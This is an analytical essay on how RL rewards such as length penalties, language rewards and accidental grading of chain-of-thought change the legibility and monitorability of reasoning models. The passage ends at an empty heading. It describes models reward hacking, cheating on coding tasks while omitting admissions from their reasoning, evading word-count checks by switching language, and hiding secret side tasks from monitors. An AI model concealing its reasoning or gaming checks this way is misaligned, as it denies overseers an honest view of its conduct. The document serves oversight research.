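The simplest version charges a fixed price for every token:

$$R = c - \lambda |y|$$

A simple length penalty sets the reward to c − λ|y|, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and λ is the penalty per token. Suppose a model writes, "The train travels for 3 hours at 60 miles per hour, so it covers 3 × 60 = 180 miles." In another attempt it writes, "3h × 60 = 180." If these take 25 and 9 tokens and λ is 0.01, the full sentence gets a reward of 0.75 and the shorter one gets 0.91. A reward for correctness alone would give both 1.

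As with SPAR's entropy bonus, GRPO can make even a tiny penalty matter, because it divides differences in reward by their standard deviation. In a group of only these two answers, the note gets an advantage of +1 and the sentence −1, whether λ is 0.01 or 0.0001. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) left this division out of their experiment to avoid the problem. With the division, a growing share of the training concerns only length as the model learns to solve its problems.

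The simple formula also favors short wrong answers over long wrong ones, which encourages a model to stop early on hard problems. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes several remedies, such as applying the penalty only after the model reaches a target accuracy. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) penalize a long solution only if the model has already mastered the problem and found a shorter one. Their method shortened responses by 20–40% with similar or better accuracy.

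### What compression predicts

A model can shorten its reasoning by leaving out redundant text, such as a fourth check of the same sum. It can also skip steps it needs and make more mistakes. Compression in the strict sense means expressing the same steps in fewer tokens, and even then the result may still be readable, as in "3h × 60 = 180".

If compression causes strange text, each token should carry more information as training goes on. The reasoning should also get shorter without becoming less accurate, though dropping useless text would have the same effect. Rewriting the reasoning is a more distinctive test. If a model relies on a code, an ordinary paraphrase should lose some of the coded information and make the model less accurate, and writing everything out in full should take many more tokens. DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations don't fit the last prediction, since 1a3orn's written-out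 version was slightly shorter.

### Information per token in Qwen3

A small experiment posted on a forum looked for dense text in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The experimenter counted how often each token appeared in the model's reasoning and calculated the entropy of those frequencies:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of the text made up of token i, and the result is in bits. Entropy is high when a text uses many tokens about equally often, and low when a few tokens make up most of it. Qwen3-4B's reasoning had about 0.7 bits less entropy than an instruction-tuned counterpart's on the same prompts. Under the compression hypothesis, we would expect it to have more entropy.

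This is weak evidence, because token frequencies don't capture word order. A text that repeats A, B, C, D forever has an entropy of 2 bits per letter, and so does a text whose letters are drawn at random from those four. But a reader of the repeating text can soon predict every letter, so later letters convey no new information. Frequency entropy is only an upper limit on how much new information a token adds on average. Reasoning could therefore have a lower frequency entropy than ordinary prose, say 9 bits per token instead of 10, and still convey more information, say 4 bits per token instead of 3.

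The experimenter also points out that text written for users contains varied adjectives and other decoration, which raises its entropy without contributing to the reasoning. Training might remove this decoration first and compress the remaining text later, so entropy would fall and then rise. Testing this would require many checkpoints from a single run, and the experimenter couldn't find a public set.

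Qwen3-4B isn't an ideal model for the test either, because Alibaba taught its small models to reason by training them on larger models' responses. And a rise in entropy wouldn't have proved compression, since random text also has high entropy.

### How much text a model can lose

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* also reports an attempt to produce compressed reasoning in the larger of its two models. The prompt gave a token budget, and the reward fell as the response's length moved away from it in either direction.

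The first run mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens. After 8,000 examples, the model had become more concise with little loss of accuracy. It still used about 270 tokens when its budget was 10, and it answered 86.5% of those problems correctly, compared with 88.8% when its budget was 500.

A longer training run with a budget of 50 tokens mostly destroyed the reasoning. In one problem, A runs 200 metres in 18 seconds and beats B by 7 seconds, and the model has to find the gap in metres. The model wrote that the runners' speeds and the difference in their times were known, then twice gave the answer as 14 metres. The correct answer is 56. The text is readable but contains no calculation. The model had learned to hit the budget exactly, because the reward penalised even small misses.

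In another run, the researchers allowed a margin around the budget and gradually reduced it. The model ended up averaging about 180 tokens, and its accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. Its reasoning was "not always very coherent" but generally legible. It often listed the steps and left the calculations for the answer that followed. None of the runs produced reasoning that was both unreadable and effective. The SPAR researchers note that larger models or better reward functions might give a different result.

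In the clearest report of a length reward producing gibberish, the reward was meant to make the reasoning longer. The commenter who trained a small Qwen model to forecast events found that its reasoning was shrinking, apparently because the task was too hard for reasoning to help. A reward for staying near 600 tokens, with a wide margin, produced normal text. A target of 1,000 tokens produced strange text, and 1,600 produced complete gibberish. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a model can write nonsense to reach a length target when more reasoning doesn't help with the task.

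A model with little text to spare pays for shortening in accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) applied the simple penalty, with λ = 0.005, to a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned to reason briefly. After 50 steps, its average response to GSM8K problems had fallen from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward on these problems still rose:

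$$0.539 - 0.005 \times 78.4 \approx 0.15$$

$$0.356 - 0.005 \times 29.4 \approx 0.21$$

With this length penalty, saving 49 tokens raised the reward more than the lost accuracy lowered it. A code that kept the accuracy would have earned a much higher reward, about 0.39 at the same length, but the model didn't find one in 50 steps.

Models that write at length can often write much less without losing accuracy. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping*, Liu et al. (2026) cut token use by 64% and raised the score on the 2024 AIME by 5.3 points. They found that the shorter reasoning had fewer redundant "self-reflections", in which a model stops to reconsider its work. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports that accuracy in both math and coding peaks at an intermediate length. A model that writes more than this can therefore improve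 by writing less, without making its text denser.

A model can also save tokens by choosing a shorter method. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a 2026 project by Luc Feron and a colleague, cut the output of Qwen3-4B to about 15% of its original length. They saw no degenerate text, although they didn't score readability. In one test, the model had to find a single spelling mistake in a 2,500-token text. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. A version trained with a length penalty was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. It chose this shortcut at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed its plan as well as its wording.

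### Readability and monitorability under length penalties

The closest thing to a direct test of readability comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions, penalising length only when all eight answers to a question were correct:

$$r_i = c_i - g \cdot \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\text{med}}}{\ell_{\text{max}} - \ell_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

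Here ℓ_i is the length of response i, ℓ_med and ℓ_max are the median and maximum lengths in the group, and g is 1 if every answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Responses no longer than the median lose nothing, and the longest loses one point.

A judge model then scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for *legibility* and for *coverage* (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The table shows the square root of the product of the two scores.

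| GPT-OSS-120B | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reasoning length on GPQA (tokens) | 681 | 315 | 230 |
| Legibility and coverage, GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Accuracy, GPQA-Diamond | 50.4% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| Accuracy, AIME | 77.9% | 60.8% | 58.8% |

The reasoning lost two thirds of its length, but its combined score fell by only 0.31. Anwar and colleagues describe the damage as missing steps and don't report legibility separately. If legibility had stayed at a perfect 4, a fall in coverage from about 3.6 to 3.0 would have produced the same decline, so missing steps could explain all of it. The loss of accuracy is also evidence against the idea that the model learned an efficient code, particularly on AIME, where it became much worse.

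The shorter reasoning was easier for the model to control. The model obeyed 3.2% of instructions about its reasoning before the penalty and 9.1% after 200 steps of training with it. Adjusting for length reduces the 9.1% to 6.1%, so shorter text accounts for about half of the increase.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of length pressure on two Qwen3 models and Olmo3-7B. ThinkPrune cuts off any response that exceeds a fixed limit, L1 gives the model a target length in the prompt, and a method from Moonshot AI rewards correct answers for being shorter than others in their group. All three methods trained the models on competition math.

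To test monitorability, they added information that might bias the model's answer and asked another model to judge from the reasoning whether it had. When the information concerned the user's own views, the monitorability score never fell by more than 0.08, even where the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The text they print is ordinary English, and one of the shortest chains of thought begins, "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects".

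The result was worse for medical questions with a misleading hint, where Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 at the smallest L1 budget, 512 tokens. Its reasoning often still mentioned the hint but presented it as confirmation of a medical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". Among answers that followed the hint, the share with this kind of reasoning rose from 11% to 37%. Qwen3-8B more often left the hint out altogether. Both models' reasoning was still readable, but a monitor could miss the reason for the answer.

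The size of the drop depended more on how far training had compressed a model's reasoning than on the reasoning's final length. Olmo3-7B wrote longer reasoning at the smallest L1 budget than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 to Qwen3-8B's 0.83. A token limit alone is therefore a poor guide to whether reasoning will stay useful to a monitor.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness by testing whether the reasoning helped other models predict the trained model's answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the trained models answered less consistently. If a model gives different answers to the same question, even an excellent explanation of one answer won't predict the next. Faithfulness rose slightly in one version of Qwen3-8B whose reasoning was 65% shorter.

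*Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports that length penalties made models more likely to say they had relied on a hint, which conflicts with the results of Lewis-Lim and colleagues. The increase remained after adjusting for response length, and Feron and a colleague couldn't explain it. They also found that an earlier study had reported a decline partly because it searched for words like "professor" without checking whether the model said it was relying on the professor. Different hints and scoring methods could also explain the disagreement with Lewis-Lim and colleagues.

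Xiong and colleagues provide some indirect support for short reasoning. When they let their models write longer responses during training, monitorability was lower in most subjects, even where the models performed better. But they changed a length cap, which doesn't reward a model for writing less than the cap allows.

A badly designed length penalty can still change the language of the reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which the penalty counted words, and models learned to exploit it by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces would find very few. The length penalty caused this drift, but the models exploited how length was measured and didn't need a new code.

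### Dropping words

Clark and colleagues ran the clearest controlled test of how a length penalty affects grammar. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The model could express many of the events in two equally correct ways, such as "knew that the answer was wrong" and "knew the answer was wrong", which is one token shorter. They trained 24 versions of the model, using three random seeds for each of four length-penalty strengths, both with and without a KL penalty.

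With neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty, the share of short versions varied from 0% to 100% depending on the seed. Both versions earned the same reward, so which one became more common was a matter of chance. Without a KL penalty, any length penalty, even 0.01 per token, led to the short version in all three seeds. The models then dropped "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions they had trained on. People drop it too, but they are more likely to keep it when the next words are hard to predict.

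A KL penalty made the change more gradual. Take two correct sentences, one of them Δ tokens shorter than the other, and let the odds be the probability of the short one divided by that of the long one. In the best possible model under both penalties,

$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$$

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose the original model uses each version half the time and the short one saves a single token. With the value of β that Clark and colleagues used, 0.04, a λ of 0.01 would raise the share of short versions to only 56%, while a λ of 0.1 would raise it to 92%. The balance between the two penalties therefore matters more than whether a developer uses a length penalty at all.

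The habit spread to other phrases with an optional "that", such as "so that", but not much further. Only one of four less similar choices shifted, and only without a KL penalty. The shift was from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof". The models didn't learn to replace "in order to" with "to", although that would have saved two tokens. They seem to have learned particular ways of dropping words rather than a general tendency to compress.

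Clark and colleagues also looked for dense writing in the output of 14 existing models. They translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but replaces the wording. The originals from recent models contained more unusual word pairs, more nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and more clauses that omitted an optional "that" than the translated versions did. Translation tends to make any text more conventional, but it changed the older Llama models' text much less. Among the Olmo models, the difference grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning model.

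This survey covers chats, coding sessions and essays written for users, not chains of thought, and outsiders don't know which of the commercial models were trained with length penalties. The survey also doesn't show writing getting steadily denser, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

### Looking for a code

There is fairly good evidence that length penalties make models drop words, checks and sometimes necessary steps, but none that they make models invent a code, even from experiments that tried to produce one. Those experiments used small models or short runs, so they can't rule out a code in a much larger run.

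*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) reports that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reason with paraphrased versions of its own chains of thought didn't reduce its performance. If the exact wording had carried hidden information, paraphrasing should have removed some of it and hurt performance. But Claude's reasoning already looked like ordinary English, so the same test would be more informative on o3.

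o3's text doesn't look especially compressed. Writing "disclaim disclaim" uses more tokens than writing the word once, as a commenter on 1a3orn's post points out. A length penalty might do more to explain a word like "watchers", because a single label is shorter than "whoever may be checking this answer". But "graders" would be just as convenient, so saving space can explain why a model uses a label without explaining why it picks an odd one.

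## Training that rewards or corrects the reasoning text itself

Developers can also make part of the reward depend on the reasoning text. The simplest version rewards a model for reasoning in a single language, which a program can check without judging whether the reasoning is good. These rewards usually work if they are strong enough, but the measured loss of accuracy ranges from zero to about 18 points.

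### DeepSeek's and Mistral's language rewards

DeepSeek gave R1 a language-consistency reward equal to the share of target-language words in its chain of thought. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company added this directly to the rest of the reward, for both reasoning problems and other data. If a correct answer earns 1, a correct solution with 10% foreign words gets 1.9 and one with none gets 2. A model that switched languages completely would lose a full point, so switching would break even only if it raised the chance of a correct answer from 0 to 100%. An occasional foreign word lowers the reward only slightly, though GRPO magnifies small differences when every answer in a group is correct.

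DeepSeek tested the reward by training its seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without it. The model's language consistency gradually declined without the reward but stayed stable with it. Accuracy with the reward was comparable on a math benchmark and slightly lower on a coding one. DeepSeek plots these results without stating exact scores, so the size of the drop is only roughly known. The company accepted the drop because people prefer the more readable text.

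Mistral AI used a smaller reward for its first reasoning model, described in *Magistral* (2025). In early experiments without any language constraint, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, although the text was coherent. Mistral then translated 10% of the training problems into six other languages. The model earned an extra 0.1 if a classifier found that the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language, compared with 1 for a correct answer in the right format.

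The larger Magistral model then followed the user's language with little mixing. It had no cold start on reasoning examples, so such examples can't explain its consistency, though they might explain R1's. But Mistral also instructed the model to reason in the user's language, so the reward may not be the only cause.

Mistral says that performance held up, but doesn't report a matching run without the language reward. On the 2024 AIME, the model scored 73.6% in English and between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish) in the other languages. Mistral suggests that the constraint on reasoning may have caused this gap, but adds that the original model had a similar gap.

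### Tracing a claim of no cost

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites an experiment as evidence that a reward for accuracy alone drove language consistency to zero, and that a language reward restored it "at no accuracy cost". The experiment supports the claim about the drop to zero, but not the claim that consistency was restored at no accuracy cost.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, trained two Qwen models that had learned to reason from R1's output. The training used math questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, and began with a cold start on about 20,000 examples of reasoning in those languages. Their language reward gives the whole response −1 if software detects any language other than the question's in the reasoning or answer. A wrong answer in the right language gets 0, so it scores higher than a correct answer in English.

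They also tried a bonus of 0.1, based on Mistral's, and an *alignment reward*. The alignment reward gives a correct answer up to one extra point if its reasoning reaches the same intermediate results as the model's own English solution. DeepSeek-V3 judges the match. The table shows the results for the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model in the five training languages.

| Training | Entirely in the question's language | Correct | Both |
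|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.0% | 34.8% | 3.9% |
| Cold start | 23.7% | 19.2% | 7.4% |
| Cold start, then accuracy reward | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Same, with 0.1 language bonus | 0.0% | 46.8% | 0.0% |
| Same, with strict language reward | 99.2% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Same, with strict language and alignment rewards | 99.2% | 35.6% | 35.4% |

The strict language reward lowered accuracy by 18.3 points compared with the accuracy reward alone, and the alignment reward recovered only 3.9 of those points. The claim of no loss of accuracy may come from a comparison with the original model, which scored 34.8%. Zhang and colleagues make a similar comparison when they write that their method "almost overcomes the trade-off" between language and accuracy. But the original model had no reinforcement learning on these questions, so it's the wrong baseline for measuring the language reward's effect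 on accuracy.

The larger model, with seven billion parameters, lost less accuracy. It scored 65.9% when trained with only the accuracy reward and 57.2% when trained with the language and alignment rewards. A second round of training raised the lower score to 61.8%, but the accuracy-only version had no second round.

### Why the price differs

Four experiments report accuracy with and without a language reward. The first column of figures counts words for the Korean and Ukrainian rows, chains of thought for the Greek row, and whole responses for the last row.

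| Model and questions | In the intended language, without → with reward | Accuracy, without → with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B after Greek fine-tuning, Greek reasoning questions | 98.2% → 98.0% | 77.2% → 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Korean general knowledge | 71.6% → 75.2% | 31.5% → 31.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Ukrainian math | 0.3% → 81.6% | 70.9% → 62.5% |
| 1.5B model distilled from R1, math in five languages | 0.0% → 99.2% | 50.0% → 31.7% |

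The reward reduced performance most where it prevented a complete switch to another language. The Greek model already reasoned in Greek, so the reward had almost nothing to change. DeepSeek's loss was probably small for the same reason, since its test model kept most of its words in the intended language even without the reward. The Greek result comes from one run per reward, though, and differences between random seeds could hide a loss of several points.

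The Ukrainian and five-language models lost accuracy because they were better at solving problems in English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* gives evidence for this from a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model that switched to English after training on Chinese questions. Before training, it solved 35.8% of test problems in English but not in Chinese. After training, that share fell to 9.9%, and it solved 79.7% in both languages. It had apparently learned to use its English ability on Chinese questions, which a language reward would have prevented.

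The exact form of the intervention seems to matter less. The Ukrainian experiment also included a fixed bonus for responses with at least half their words in Ukrainian, and a filter that discarded mostly English attempts and sampled new ones. Accuracy was 62.1% with the bonus and 63.8% with the filter, close to the 62.5% for a reward like DeepSeek's. The filter didn't change the reward, so most of the loss must come from having to reason in Ukrainian. Llama still improved on its original 53.8%, but only about half as much as when it could switch languages.

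The size of the reward does decide whether a model switches. With Mistral's weights, a correct answer adds 0.9 and the right language adds 0.1. If p_own and p_English are the chances of a correct answer in each language, reasoning in the question's language earns more when

$$0.9\,p_{\text{own}} + 0.1 > 0.9\,p_{\text{English}}$$

so the bonus is enough only if English is less than about 11 points better. Magistral's gaps between English and other languages were 4.3 to 9.9 points, and it kept to the user's language. For Zhang and colleagues' smaller model, the gap between the accuracy-only and strict-language versions was 18.3 points, and the same bonus failed completely.

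Their larger model is a closer test. Its average gap was 8.7 points by the same estimate, using the version with both the language and alignment rewards. The bonus kept over 90% of responses in the right language for Japanese, French, Portuguese and Thai, but none for Korean, which had the widest gap, at 12.9 points. The size of the gap doesn't exactly predict whether responses stay in the right language, since Japanese stayed above 90% with a gap of 12.2 points.

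Accuracy in that run fell only where the model kept the language. In Japanese it was 47.0%, compared with 66.1% under the accuracy reward alone, while in Korean it was 66.9%, compared with 65.2%.

A stricter reward prevents language switching but can make learning harder. *LANG* (2026) gives a reward of 1 only if the language, format and answer are all right, and 0 otherwise. If a model can't yet solve a problem in the required language, every attempt gets 0, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from that group of attempts.

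Requiring one language also rules out solutions that might have helped the model learn. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) instead samples solutions in several languages during training. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO, this raised average accuracy on a multilingual math test by 6.6 points.

Reasoning in a language other than English can also lower accuracy only slightly. Dobler and colleagues found that rewarding English instead of the question's language usually raised scores by only a few points. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's drop in performance as consistent with their theorem that limiting drift limits reward. But a model that is better at math in English would lose accuracy under a reward for using another language even if the theorem were false, so these results don't show that keeping English readable lowers accuracy. None of these experiments compared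 plain English with a stranger kind of English, and a chain of thought full of o3's "watchers" and "scoreboard" would pass a check for English.

### Rewarding solutions that are easy to check

An earlier project rewarded readability more directly. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to solve school-level math problems correctly could make its solutions harder for people to check. They then trained a small model, the *verifier*, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model, the *prover*, to write solutions for the verifier to judge.

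The prover earned reward for solutions that the verifier accepted, but these had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. Kirchner and colleagues then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process, so the verifier gradually became harder to fool.

As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. The experiment used easy problems and short solutions, so this gap could be quite different for a modern reasoning model.

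The published recipes for R1 and Magistral don't include such a game. Some later projects have a model read the reasoning but leave out the adversary. One example is Zhang and colleagues' alignment reward, which worked only with a capable judge. When they replaced DeepSeek-V3 as the judge with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, 31.7% of responses for the training languages were both correct and in the right language, the same as with no alignment reward. For the other languages, the share fell from 37.2% to 34.1%.

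### Whether good-looking reasoning stays informative

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can earn a reward for better-looking reasoning by changing only the text. The reasoning would then look better, but readers would learn less from it about how the model reached its answer.

Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its coding attempts and admits it in its reasoning nine times out of ten. A developer deducts reward whenever a judge finds cheating in the reasoning. The penalty applies to the 9% of attempts that admit cheating, while the 1% that cheat without admitting it keep their full reward. On tasks where cheating passes tests that honest work fails, cheating without admitting it now earns the most reward. Training could make the model admit cheating less often without making it cheat less, and the developer would see fewer warnings.

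Hiding a thought can earn a model more reward if training grades the content of its reasoning as well as its answer, but not if training grades only the answer.

Models exploit rewards that come from another model's judgement. When DeepSeek used a model of human preferences to score helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only briefly, at the end of R1's training. It scored helpfulness only on the final answer, partly to limit interference with the reasoning. But the harmlessness score also covered the reasoning, so it could have taught R1 to leave out alarming thoughts as well as to avoid harmful answers.

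Even a reward based entirely on fixed rules can favor text that contains no reasoning. Before training their Greek model, Kirouane and Petrocheilos wrote 28 responses designed to cheat their reward. An early draft of the reward gave full marks to fluent Greek text with no calculation in it. They then required the reasoning to contain an intermediate value other than the final answer. This blocks the simplest trick, but a model could still write a plausible calculation unrelated to how it found the answer.

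The usual reply is that a narrow check, such as a reward for using a single language or a penalty for repeated tokens, puts much less pressure on the content of the reasoning. "I'll solve this properly" and "I'll hard-code the expected output" are both English, so a language reward scores them the same and gives the model no direct incentive to hide the second plan. A judge that scores whether reasoning seems honest or sensible would treat the two sentences very differently. By this argument, narrow checks are less risky than rewarding reasoning that a judge rates highly.

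The reply is convincing for direct pressure, but a narrow check can still affect content indirectly. A model that handles some step better in another language might leave that step out of the text to keep the language reward, as models under length penalties leave out steps. A check can also have gaps, such as Mistral's classifier ignoring code blocks, so foreign-language reasoning inside one could go undetected. Kirouane and Petrocheilos included this trick among their 28 tests. These are possibilities, and none of the experiments with language rewards measured whether the reasoning became less informative.

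One could measure this by training two copies of a model on tasks that allow cheating, one with a language reward and one without, and comparing how often each copy cheats and how often it admits to cheating. If the reward affected only the language, both copies should admit to cheating equally often. This comparison would also be useful for rewards that developers apply by accident, such as when a grader meant to score only the answer also sees the reasoning.

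## Three accounts of why OpenAI's and Anthropic's models read so differently

Both OpenAI and Anthropic use a lot of reinforcement learning, yet o3's reasoning is full of odd uses of words like "watchers" and "illusions", while Claude's reads like ordinary English. Neither company has published a training recipe as detailed as DeepSeek's, so outsiders can't check the proposed causes against how the models were trained.

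Three people have argued about this in forum threads. Bronson Schoen, of Apollo Research, thinks words change their meaning under reinforcement learning unless the developer acts to prevent it, so models that stay readable probably had pressure on their reasoning text. nostalgebraist thinks a readable starting point can keep a run readable, and that o3 is the outlier. 1a3orn thinks the style comes mostly from the data used between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and that o3's oddities are defects.

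### What each of them claims

Schoen argues that semantic drift happens by default when the reward depends only on the answer, citing o3, R1-Zero and Meta's report on its coding model CWM. Meta found that gibberish usually became rarer early in reinforcement learning but could increase later, when some attempts containing it succeeded. Schoen doesn't say that o3 invented a language, and agrees that its long repetitions probably do nothing. Schoen also notices that Claude lacks even mild shorthand, such as "linter complaining" for "the linter is complaining". A length penalty should encourage such shorthand, so Schoen takes its absence as a sign that some other pressure favored full sentences.

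nostalgebraist doesn't claim that models write polished English by default either. On this view, the demands of current tasks leave a lot of room for different styles, and the result depends on the starting point and on messy details of the training. The argument rests mainly on the many other models that don't write like o3. If o3's style were what a simple recipe produces, some other lab that didn't care much about readability should have ended up with it too. R1-Zero is the best-known attempt at such a recipe, and nostalgebraist remembers its reasoning as much more legible than o3's.

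1a3orn emphasises *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which developers train a model on selected text, often including an older model's reasoning. Developers probably repeat the cycle of midtraining and reinforcement learning several times, so one model's style can carry over to the next. 1a3orn attributes o3's repetition to bugs, and expects that better training would have made the model both clearer and more capable. If so, OpenAI would have a commercial reason to eliminate the repetition. 1a3orn at first suspected that the published o3 samples were one-in-a-thousand oddities, but withdrew this when a commenter pointed to the word statistics.

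### Claude's reasoning and the graders

Anthropic's disclosures give Schoen's account some support. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases the code included preference models, which could have scored the style of the reasoning as well as the answer. The affected episodes all involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, or a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

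Anthropic gave lower or more detailed figures in August, which thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes.

| Model | April 2026: episodes affected | August 2026: exposed episodes used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Affected, no share given | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Affected, no share given | No figure quoted |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not covered | 1.4% |
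| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not covered | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not covered | 2.7% |

The August figures count only episodes that Anthropic used in training, which may be why Mythos Preview's share is lower. thezvi treats the figures as lower bounds because Anthropic says it has repeatedly thought it had removed nearly all the leaks, then found more.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6. It affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, but most of those came near the end of training. Graders also saw the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

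Schoen had argued before the April report that Claude's reasoning was under pressure, either deliberately or through spillover. This was a risky prediction because Anthropic said it had stopped training on the reasoning, but it turned out to be at least partly right. However, the disclosures show only that pressure existed. Anthropic doesn't know how much the exposure affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, and nobody has shown that it kept the text readable.

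A rough calculation helps to show when it could have. Take the earlier example of a useless word with a weak link to correct answers, which pushes the word up by 0.05 in an average group of eight attempts. Suppose graders see the reasoning in 8% of groups and dislike the word. To cancel the push from the other 92%, they would have to push it down in each exposed group by

$$\frac{0.92 \times 0.05}{0.08} \approx 0.58$$

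That seems achievable for a preference model that penalizes strange wording. With Opus 4.8's 0.27%, the required push is about 18.5. GRPO can't produce a push that large, because the negative advantages in a group of eight add up to at most 4 in size. Anthropic hasn't said what algorithm it uses, so this is only an illustration, but leaks on the scale of Opus 4.8's probably can't keep a model readable by themselves. If that model's reasoning is as clear as its predecessors', something else must be helping to keep it readable.

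### Other routes for pressure on Claude

One possible explanation is that Mythos Preview inherited readable reasoning from earlier Claude models. Early in its training, Anthropic used supervised learning on transcripts from those models. They had been trained the same way on transcripts from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Some of the supervised data had also passed through filters with access to the reasoning. Pressure that Anthropic applied years ago could therefore still affect Mythos Preview, even though its own graders saw very little of its reasoning.

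This fact fits all three accounts, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Schoen can count the old incentive as pressure on the text, nostalgebraist can count the transcripts as a good starting point, and 1a3orn can call the whole process midtraining. The incentive Anthropic describes concerned harmful content. A model could learn to leave harmful thoughts out of clipped notes just as well as out of full sentences, so the incentive doesn't directly explain the readable prose.

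Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude puts less of its reasoning into its chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, largely because training has in effect optimised that text. He also guesses that the accidents weren't the main reason. Claude doesn't seem to distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its answers, and sometimes does its thinking in the answer. Training that makes answers pleasant to read could then do the same for the reasoning, even if no grader saw it.

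Epoch AI, a research group, found a little evidence for this. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the same on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, however much room it had for reasoning, but extra room did help on an easier competition-style test. Epoch AI suggested that the format caused the difference, since the FrontierMath test gives a model several turns and Claude could think across them.

OpenAI's models seem to keep their reasoning and answers further apart. o3's answers contain little of the private vocabulary in its reasoning, and Schoen says the model reacts to that vocabulary in a user's message as if it had never seen it. If the separation is real, training on o3's answers would have done little to make its reasoning more readable. This might explain much of the difference between the companies' models without any deliberate decision about readability. Researchers could test this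 by giving copies of one model the same training on answers while varying how clearly the format separates answers from reasoning.

Claude's plain English doesn't seem to hide a code. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase, the model solved math problems just as well. This is evidence about how the model uses what it writes, but it doesn't show what the model leaves out. According to thezvi's summary of the August report, Anthropic believes the leaks substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning. The evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic didn't see evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

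### OpenAI's accidental grading

Redwood Research credited OpenAI with apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from this kind of optimisation, and noted that those models seem quite willing to write down an intention to misbehave. But OpenAI, too, has accidentally graded its models' reasoning during training. Its 2026 paper *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* concludes that this probably had no substantial effect on monitorability.

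OpenAI had an outside reviewer look at the evidence. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added. The investigation examined whether a monitor could still use the reasoning, so it leaves open whether the wording changed.

These accidents weaken any argument that depends on knowing which models had "no pressure" on their reasoning. Schoen is right that outsiders don't know what Google or xAI did to their models' reasoning, and the companies may not fully know either. Redwood Research estimates that someone checking 100 random reward inputs would probably have caught the error that affected Mythos Preview. If 8% of episodes were exposed, the chance of finding at least one of them would be about 99.98%. The earlier Opus 4.6 error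 exposed only 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had about a 1% chance of catching it.

### o3 before and after safety training

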